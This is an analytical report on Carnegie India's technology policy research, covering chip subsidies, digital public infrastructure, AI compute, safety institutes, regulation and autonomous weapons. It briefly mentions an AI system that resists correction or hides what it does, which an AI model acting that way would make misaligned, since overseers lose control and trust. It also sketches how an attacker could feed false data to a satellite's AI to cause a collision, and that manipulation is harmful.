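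Bhandari took stock in August 2025, in Carnegie Endowment's *India’s Semiconductor Mission* (2025). He counted as progress:

- ten approved projects, four of them cleared on 12 August 2025
- a $10 billion fab by Tata Electronics, for which the Taiwanese company PSMC is providing design and construction support
- packaging plants in several states, including Gujarat, Assam and Odisha
- a working division of labour, in which Delhi approves a project and the states then compete to add incentives

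Competition between states supports Bhandari's older point about money. Gujarat adds 40 percent to the central government's capital subsidy and several other states add 50 percent, but Gujarat has attracted the most important projects. Uttar Pradesh allows total support of up to 100 percent of eligible costs and had not interested any major chip company, although one of the ten projects is there. Bhandari attributed Gujarat's success to an early policy, a large dedicated industrial site, quick execution and the suppliers who followed Micron.

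He found two main gaps. India was doing little to develop its own chip design software, a market that three American companies control, and Indian firms still owned few of the chip designs that Indians produced. He suggested focusing on products that no country yet dominates, such as new medical diagnostic devices.

Later figures support his view on design. By December 2025 the government's incentive scheme for chip design had supported only 23 companies, according to IMPRI's *India Semiconductor Mission 2.0 (2026)*. Planned investment in the ten manufacturing projects totalled 1.6 trillion rupees, but the government was spending less on the overall programme than it had budgeted. Bhandari's claim that the mission had "paid off, for now" was premature, because he was counting approvals and investments rather than chips. Announced projects can also fail. A consortium agreed in 2022 to invest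 $3 billion in Karnataka but never did.

### The case against the subsidies

Chaudhuri and Bhandari cite some economists, unnamed in their text, who think a subsidy race for chips could be "ruinous" for India. These economists think India has few natural advantages in the industry and that the subsidies would create few jobs for the money. They also suspect the government of chasing prestige. Malaysia and Vietnam already have large Intel plants and experienced suppliers.

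The Micron figures show why jobs are a weak argument for the policy. The plant should create up to 5,000 direct jobs with a public contribution of about $1.9 billion, or roughly $385,000 per direct job. Counting the 15,000 indirect jobs that the two governments also expected lowers the figure to about $96,000 per job, which is still a lot in India.

Chaudhuri and Bhandari replied that the subsidies were as much a geopolitical bet as an economic one. They argued that India would gain a place in a supply chain that other countries want to move away from China, and that some packaging firms in Southeast Asia are Chinese-owned and could be a security risk. They predicted eight to ten packaging plants by 2026, with up to 60,000 direct jobs. A total of 60,000 would mean at least 6,000 jobs per plant, more than Micron's own upper estimate.

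The security argument has critics too. The economist Raghuram Rajan wrote in 2022 that "friend-shoring", or moving supply chains to friendly countries, would raise costs and increase conflict without making supply more reliable. In his chapter that year, Bhandari answered that trade had not stopped China from putting economic pressure on South Korea and Japan. This is a fair reply to the hope that trade prevents conflict, but it doesn't show that plants in India are worth the money. To show that, he would need to estimate how much a shortage would cost India and how much of that loss the plants could prevent.

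Chaudhuri and Bhandari were more cautious about military chips. In September 2024 India and the United States announced a fab in India that would supply both countries' armed forces. They noted that an earlier American scheme to buy military chips from "trusted" factories had failed because the orders were small and varied, the paperwork was heavy and few suppliers had long contracts. Military sales never exceeded 2 percent of any participating factory's total. They recommended that the Indian fab also sell to commercial customers, as planned.

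They also complained that the US State Department wanted a second assessment of India's chip industry when industry associations had already done one. They may have been right about the delay, but they weren't quite neutral, since the first assessment acknowledges Bhandari's contributions.

### Export controls and trusted partnerships

On 24 November 2026, Bhandari interviewed Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations for the centre's podcast, and India's reliance on foreign designs came up again. According to Carnegie India's *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Trusted Partnerships*, Demarais said that India pays about eight times as much for intellectual property as it earns from it, compared with roughly three times for the eurozone.

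Demarais argued that export controls hurt the target at first but push it to become self-sufficient, so they work better when a coalition applies them. Companies, not governments, decide how to respond to the threat of sanctions, and they respond to uncertainty by finding backup suppliers. American controls on an advanced AI model had shown customers that such products come with an "off switch", so reliability could become as important to buyers as capability.

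The programme's researchers had mostly treated export controls as an obstacle that closer ties with Washington would remove. But if Demarais is right, even a trusted partner can cut off supply, so India needs alternatives to friendly countries too. She expected middle powers such as India to settle between building their own capacity and choosing a side. Bhandari had already moved some way towards favouring self-reliance in *Build, Not Buy* (2026), which applied the lessons of semiconductors to AI.

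*India's Stake in the Global Subsea Cable Race* (Bhatt, 2026) is also about dependence. The Indian Ocean region has one of the world's densest concentrations of undersea internet cables, and India accounts for a significant share of global internet traffic. But Bhatt found that India's participation in the cable business is limited.

### Digital public infrastructure

India had something to offer other countries in DPI, and it used its 2023 G20 presidency to promote the idea. That May, Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) wrote *What is the DPI Approach?* to give negotiators a common language. They named three elements: shared technical design, rules and institutions to govern it, and private companies that build services on top of it.

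Their design principles were that systems should work with one another, governments should be able to change one part without rebuilding the rest, open protocols are better than a single company's platform, and data should stay spread out instead of in one central store. Two days later, *What is DPI?* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2023) proposed that countries work from agreed principles until they had a global definition. By the end of August the G20 members had accepted a suggested framework for DPI. The researchers were close to this process, and Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, was advising India's finance ministry on DPI, so again the essays should not be treated as outside advice that governments then took.

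India's instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), is the standard example. The National Payments Corporation runs the common protocol, and banks and apps connect to it, so a customer who uses Google's app can pay a shopkeeper who uses PhonePe. No company has to build a whole payment network, and users can change apps without changing banks. UPI handled more than 12 billion transactions a month in early 2024.

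*The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Varma, Matthan and colleagues, 2024) used UPI to argue that open infrastructure prevents monopolies. But the three apps it named belong to Google, Meta (which owns WhatsApp) and Walmart. An open protocol lets small firms in, but it doesn't enable them to compete with companies of that size. All three companies and the National Payments Corporation are connected to the programme's funding.

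Varma and colleagues were mainly interested in how other countries could get such systems quickly. A government that builds its own usually hires a consultant, writes specifications, runs tenders and waits one to three years before a trial can begin. They proposed a ready-made package instead, which they called "DPI as a packaged solution", or DaaS. It would work like this:

1. A government picks a use, such as digital payments, and a ministry to sponsor it.
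2. Certified vendors compete to supply the same standard package of open-source software, training, contracts and model laws.
3. The vendor installs the package on a public or private cloud and adapts it to local law.
4. The government controls the system and its data, and can later move to a custom-built version.

They expected trials to start within three to six months. The model would suit small countries best, and more than seventy-five jurisdictions have fewer than a million people.

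The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure in Bengaluru and the EkStep Foundation soon planned a trial, which several countries had already joined, GovInsider reported in *The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure to launch DPI-as-a-Packaged-Solution*. Pramod Varma, the paper's first author and formerly chief architect of Aadhaar, co-chairs the centre and is EkStep's chief technology officer, so this was not really a case of others adopting the programme's idea.

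R. K. Misra's role in this work is unclear, but he probably contributed more by bringing people together than through research. He was not an author of any of these DPI papers, and his own research is on cities and transport, according to Carnegie Endowment's *R. K. Misra*. He helps organise the Global Technology Summit, where Varma and his co-authors presented an early version of their proposal to experts from twenty-five countries in 2023.

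Critics worry about whom such systems harm and who gains power from them. Devex's *How to go from digital silos to inclusive digital public infrastructure* points out that India's experience raises questions about exclusion, though many consider it a model of inclusion. Tech Policy Press' *India's Digital Infrastructure Is Going Global* describes Aadhaar and UPI as part of how the state tracks its population, and their export as a source of diplomatic leverage. In India, the advocacy group IT for Change wants to bring the public back into the country's digital public infrastructure policy, as it argues in *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025).

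Massally and colleagues conceded that DPI could "exclude and surveil people". They proposed to build privacy into the software, let users decide who sees their data, and make services affordable and available in several languages. Varma and colleagues added that outside experts could inspect the open-source code for back doors, and that each country would keep control of its own system.

These are good answers to the fear that a vendor or a foreign government will misuse the data, but they are much weaker against a country's own government. The package gives that government exclusive administrative control, and Massally and colleagues count it as an advantage that regulators could change policy directly by changing the protocol. A government that wanted to watch its citizens would find this useful too. Inspecting code also can't show how many people a system wrongly turns away from a pension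 or a food ration. Neither paper gives figures on that, though India had more than a decade of experience with Aadhaar to draw on.

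## From 2024: artificial intelligence in civilian and military use

In February 2024 the programme published two essays on AI, based on discussions at the Global Technology Summit a few months earlier. The following month India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees ($1.3 billion). The government was still deciding how to spend this money when the researchers wrote the essays.

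*India's AI Strategy* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) examined what India would need to use AI widely. India's new privacy law does not cover publicly available personal data, which may let companies train models on it, but there was little structured data in Indian languages. Advanced chips were expensive and skilled workers were scarce. Experts at the summit disagreed about whether India could manage with small, open-source models built for particular uses or needed large proprietary ones, most of them foreign. Mohanty and Sahu expected India to use both.

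They were less happy with the government's approach to risk. The government had responded to deepfakes with ad hoc advisories and legal threats, and they wanted technical guidance on applying the responsible AI principles it had published in 2021, a classification of risks, and clear rules on who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

### How much compute India needs

The other February essay, *India's Compute Conundrum* (Mohanty and Ranjan, 2024), asked whether India should buy as much compute as possible or make better use of what it had. Small models need less compute, so a country that mainly wants applications for farming or health could stay out of the global race for chips. But China was expanding its capacity for strategic reasons, and India might need more once hundreds of millions of people used these applications. The essay left the question open and recommended a national survey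 of existing capacity and future needs, and cooperation with friendly countries instead of strict rules on where computing must take place.

*Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024) then reported on a closed meeting of officials, executives, start-up founders and academics. Nearly half the IndiaAI Mission's budget was for compute, and the mission aimed for at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Many technologists thought this was too few. Meta alone expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

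Mohanty's figures show that India was far behind in computing capacity. Its National Supercomputing Mission had a capacity of 24.83 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop-days, or 3,640 days on a one-petaflop machine.

3,640 ÷ 24.83 ≈ 147 days

So all the mission's machines together, running perfectly and doing nothing else, would have needed almost five months to train a four-year-old model.

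But nobody knew how much compute Indians would use. Most start-ups seemed to be running models rather than training them, and some people suspected the existing supercomputers were underused. Mohanty recommended clearer goals, partnerships with private companies and government support for priority uses. He also recommended separate facilities for academic research and for military work, which the mission did not cover, and wanted to spread public money across software and data centres instead of concentrating it on chips.

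He reported complaints that start-ups found it hard to leave their cloud provider and that the free credits providers use to attract customers were not always transparent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the main providers, all fund the programme, so its researchers were at least willing to publish criticism of their funders' business practices. Technologists in Bengaluru proposed one remedy, which was to apply the DPI model to compute. Their Open Cloud Compute project would link many small data centres through open protocols and let customers choose among them. It had twenty-four partners by May 2024.

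### Whether India needed an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI. Britain set up the first after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of institutes. India took part in both summits but was not among the ten.

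A month later, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the existing institutes. The American one was part of a standards agency, and Singapore's was at a university. The EU's AI Office had legal powers. The British institute had no regulatory powers and worked by testing AI models, five by then. Mohanty and Bharadwaj thought an institute would give India technical expertise and a continuing voice in international talks. They thought companies would probably support it, because good testing could reduce the pressure for burdensome rules. They asked the government to start a formal discussion.

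Chaudhuri (2024) was more doubtful in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. Some of the Indians he had talked to hoped that an institute would help poorer countries influence global rules, while others feared another regulator or thought that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. He proposed a network of labs based at a leading technology university or an incubation hub, where Indian and foreign researchers would get cheap compute and adapt open-source models for farming, water and health.

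This would be a useful place, but hardly a safety institute. Chaudhuri wanted it to meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley, but he did not explain who would test dangerous models or what would happen if one failed. There was also less reason than it seemed to fear another regulator, since the British institute worked without regulatory powers.

India had announced its institute by March 2025, as part of the IndiaAI Mission. It would work as a hub with start-ups, universities and government departments around it, according to SuperKalam's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), an exam-preparation site's summary of an article in *The Hindu*. The design combines the national institute that Mohanty and Bharadwaj proposed with the network that Chaudhuri proposed. But other groups were also making suggestions. Writing from the Indian think tank The Dialogue, Sahiba (2024) already expected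 the institute to be part of the mission in *India's AI Safety Institute*.

### Regulation without a new law

*India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu 2024), published in November 2024, is the programme's most detailed study of AI regulation. It is based on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. The interviewees broadly agreed that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now, but disagreed about whether AI's risks were new and whether companies could be trusted to control them.

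Mohanty and Sahu divided the possible risks by the response they needed:

- No new rules, if there is no evidence of harm, if existing law or industrial policy is enough, or if the matter is not urgent. Job losses and superintelligence belong here.
- Clarification or small amendments, as for deepfakes, which existing laws mostly cover.
- New rules where markets fail. Examples are a right to object to automated decisions and a duty to disclose how certain AI systems work.

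They wanted companies to regulate themselves through voluntary commitments for the next six to twelve months, while the government collected evidence, looked for gaps in the law and obtained powers to act quickly. They advised against co-regulation, in which the government endorses or helps write an industry's standards, because it was not working in India. For example, the government had rejected several such proposals from online gaming companies.

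Mohanty and Sahu define risk by the probability and severity of future harm, and they quote a legal expert who warns against regulating only after the harm has occurred. But under their roadmap, the government would classify risks "based on evidence of harm" and could impose new duties only after evidence of a market failure. That is sensible for biased hiring software, which harms people often enough to study, but it could delay rules against a rare disaster until one has happened.

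The paper's recommendations don't simply match what the funders wanted, partly because the funders disagreed with each other. Microsoft wanted new laws for "highly capable" models, while Google preferred rules for particular uses, which is closer to what Mohanty and Sahu recommended.

The government published its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025, almost a year later, and they took much the same position. *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025) quoted the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, as saying that India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation" and would use existing laws wherever possible. It is hard to credit the earlier paper with this position, since its own interviews showed that the view was already common. A government subcommittee had also written a first draft, which drew more than 2,500 public submissions before another committee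 finished the text, according to Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning*. Besides publishing, Mohanty had a chance to influence policy from inside government as a fellow of NITI Aayog.

Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* criticised the guidelines as a bet on self-regulation. It gave recent examples of harm, including a student in Faridabad who died by suicide after alleged blackmail with deepfake images. This is the kind of local evidence that Mohanty and Sahu had asked for. Their six to twelve months had passed by then, but India kept to voluntary standards and existing law. *India's AI Policy Landscape* still described that approach in June 2026.

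### The February 2026 summit

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with the theme "People, Planet, and Progress". ORF America's *India’s AI Strategy* described the Indian name, AI Impact Summit, as a deliberate move away from fear ("safety") towards opportunity ("impact"). The companies' pledges at the summit fitted this shift. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reported that participating companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests of AI systems in different languages and cultures. Both pledges were voluntary. Testing in more languages would also help with safety, but neither pledge limits what companies may build.

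Carnegie India and the Ministry of External Affairs hosted the Innovation Dialogue, an official pre-summit event, on 11 December 2025. More than 1,200 people attended the public sessions in person or online, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. After the summit, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) assessed what it had produced and what it meant for a country of the Global South to host one in the collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*. Six of the programme's seven staff wrote for the collection.

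### Adoption or self-reliance

At the December event, Chaudhuri defended India's priorities, arguing that American and Chinese discussions often revolve around superintelligence while India focuses on what AI can do now for farmers, patients and students. He did not think the government wanted to regulate AI while the technology was still developing, though he expected some rules eventually. Lokmat Times' *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025) reported the remarks, but the contrast with fear is the news agency's paraphrase.

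His main example was a service that gives 16 million farmers advice on their crops in about twenty languages. That figure shows how many people the service reaches, but not whether their harvests or incomes improved. Adoption and regulation also aren't really alternatives, since farmers have more reason to use a service if someone checks its advice.

Others in the programme worried more about what India could build for itself. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) asked whether India could compete in AI or would have only a minor role. It argued that the country had concentrated on compute and Indian-language models and neglected talent, data and research. Shruti Mittal, who drew on the same December event as Chaudhuri's remarks, warned in *Compute and Its Discontents* that countries without local compute are vulnerable to outages and "sudden restrictions".

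Bhandari went furthest in "Build, Not Buy", published on 31 July 2026. He compared the IndiaAI Mission with the India Semiconductor Mission, which subsidises chip plants. He credited the AI mission with assembling about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, almost four times its original target, but doubted that buying GPUs was the same as building an AI industry. He found that most of the government AI papers he read treated compute only as something to procure, not to manufacture. He wanted India to ask what the world needs, not just "what applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure".

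Chaudhuri measured success by how many people benefit from AI, while Bhandari looked at what India contributes to making it. Bhandari also warned that access to the most advanced models was becoming a geopolitical matter. Chaudhuri had been more hopeful about American policy. He explained that India had been dissatisfied with its classification under the Biden administration's rule on chip exports, but that rule was gone, and he was cautiously optimistic about the framework the Trump administration was considering. He cited large investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google and argued that India, as a future hub for data centres, would need a pragmatic system of export controls.

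Events in June 2026 made that optimism look risky. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An Indian hospital or bank relying on either model could have lost access for almost three weeks. Mittal's warning about sudden restrictions came true within months, though for models rather than compute.

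This supports Bhandari's case less than it seems to, because the restrictions applied to models, and an Indian chip plant would not have restored access to them. The plants he praised package chips or will make older types, so none of them would supply the processors that train advanced AI. The best protection against more restrictions like June's would be capable models that India can run on its own machines, even with imported chips, because chips already in the country are much harder to take away than a service on a foreign server. Building such models takes researchers and data, so Suri's paper from early 2025 may be the better guide to what India lacks.

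Joshi (2026) described such a compromise in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, written for a different Carnegie programme. The United Arab Emirates agreed to pay for a large supercomputer in India that would use American chips and follow Indian data rules. Joshi considered complete independence unrealistic for most countries and recommended managing dependence instead. Under the agreement, India would still need American permission for replacements and upgrades, which is Bhandari's strongest point. But India would need many years to make advanced chips itself, while the farmers in Chaudhuri's example can use AI now.

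### Autonomous weapons

Carnegie India wrote about autonomous weapons long before its other AI work. Two months after the centre opened, Reddy (2016) argued in *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons* that India was well placed to lead the global discussion. The programme returned to the subject in early 2024 with a closed online meeting on military AI and a first essay on India's position, *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024).

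A longer article, *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhatt and Bharadwaj, 2024), followed that August. It used countries' official statements to explain why UN talks on these weapons were so slow and why India still supported them. The talks take place in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty framework. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. India chaired the group in 2017, and in 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons.

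States had not agreed on how to define autonomous weapons. Eleven states, mostly Latin American, defined them as weapons that can find and attack targets without human intervention. China's definition covered only fully autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch, and Russia maintained that such weapons did not exist yet. A ban based on China's or Russia's definition would leave out most of the weapons that armies are building.

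In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted to take up the subject itself. India was one of very few countries to vote against, along with Russia. Bhatt and Bharadwaj gave three probable reasons:

- The expert group has technical and military knowledge that the General Assembly lacks.
- It had already done years of work.
- The main military powers prefer it, and rules without them would achieve little.

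India wanted a political agreement first, meaning a public commitment without legal force. Bhatt and Bharadwaj thought this could be a useful step, noting that a 1963 UN declaration on outer space had led to the Outer Space Treaty four years later.

The precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. The powers that make the group valuable by taking part have also resisted binding rules there, and consensus lets them continue. The article's account of India's military needs is weaker than its account of the diplomacy. It argues that autonomous weapons would help on remote borders and where an enemy jams communications, but its Indian examples are a countermeasure dispenser, a towing system for artillery and an uncrewed aircraft that India used to assess a hijacked ship. These examples show that autonomy is useful to India's armed forces, but not that a machine should decide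 whom to kill.

The UN secretary-general and the Red Cross had asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In *Will a UN Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Arrive Too Late?* (2026), Bhatt called the expert group's final report a key milestone towards possible rules and noted that it had drawn both praise and criticism.

A treaty would come too late for the people autonomous drones have already killed. About two years earlier, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants, probably the first such deaths, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Three civilians died in a similar attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

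The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting binding controls, but The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that a majority of states wanted them. Early on 21 November the delegates compromised. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the agreement gives countries two years to propose rules, which may be legally binding or optional.

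This result is close to what India wanted in 2024. The work stays under the convention, the major powers are still involved and a political agreement is still possible. Bhatt and Bharadwaj were right that these powers would not accept more for now. But a text in late 2028 would miss the 2026 target by two years and come too late to prevent the first use of such weapons. It might still slow their spread to other armies and armed groups.

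### AI in space

In July 2026 Bharadwaj interviewed Almudena Azcárate Ortega of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security. The interview, *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega 2026), covered how AI can predict collisions between satellites and debris and plan how to avoid them. Azcárate Ortega's main worry was that nobody can fully see how such a system reaches its decisions. This makes space operations, already secretive, even harder for rivals to interpret.

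She described how an attacker could use a satellite as a weapon by feeding its AI false data so that it steers into another satellite. There are no documented cases of this, but a victim would have trouble getting compensation. A country is liable for any damage its space objects cause on Earth, but for damage in orbit someone has to prove fault, which is difficult when one company runs the satellite and another supplies the AI. She wanted a human to take part in every decision or at least supervise the system. She also thought governments could work on voluntary guidelines and binding law at the same time, which is more flexible than India's approach to autonomous weapons, where it put political agreement first.

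### How much of the work concerns severe risks

Most of the programme's AI research is about adoption, access and national capability, including the first strategy essay, both of Mohanty's essays on compute, Chaudhuri's alternative to a safety institute, Suri's paper and "Build, Not Buy". The military work deals with human control, mainly over particular weapons and satellites. Bhatt and Bharadwaj mention the danger of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can react, but their recommendations are about diplomacy.

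Mohanty's two papers on safety institutes and regulation come closest to the risks of advanced AI. The regulation paper lists thirteen risks, including superintelligence, loss of control and the use of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control is also one of the five categories that Mohanty and Sahu wanted India to study in detail. But their source for it is a news report about Spanish police software that rated a woman as safe before her husband killed her. In that case, people relied too much on a simple scoring tool, which is a very different problem from an AI system that resists correction or hides what it is doing.

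Mohanty and Sahu wrote in their February 2024 essay that poorer countries did not want the rich world's "obsession with 'existential risk'" to hold back their progress. Their concern is reasonable, since a country that adopts AI slowly may miss out on better medicine and higher incomes. But India would not escape a disaster that began in an American or Chinese laboratory, and Mohanty and Bharadwaj had suggested a practical way for India to help prevent one, by testing models and sharing the results. Mohanty now works for Anthropic, Sahu has also left, and Bharadwaj works mainly on space and defence.
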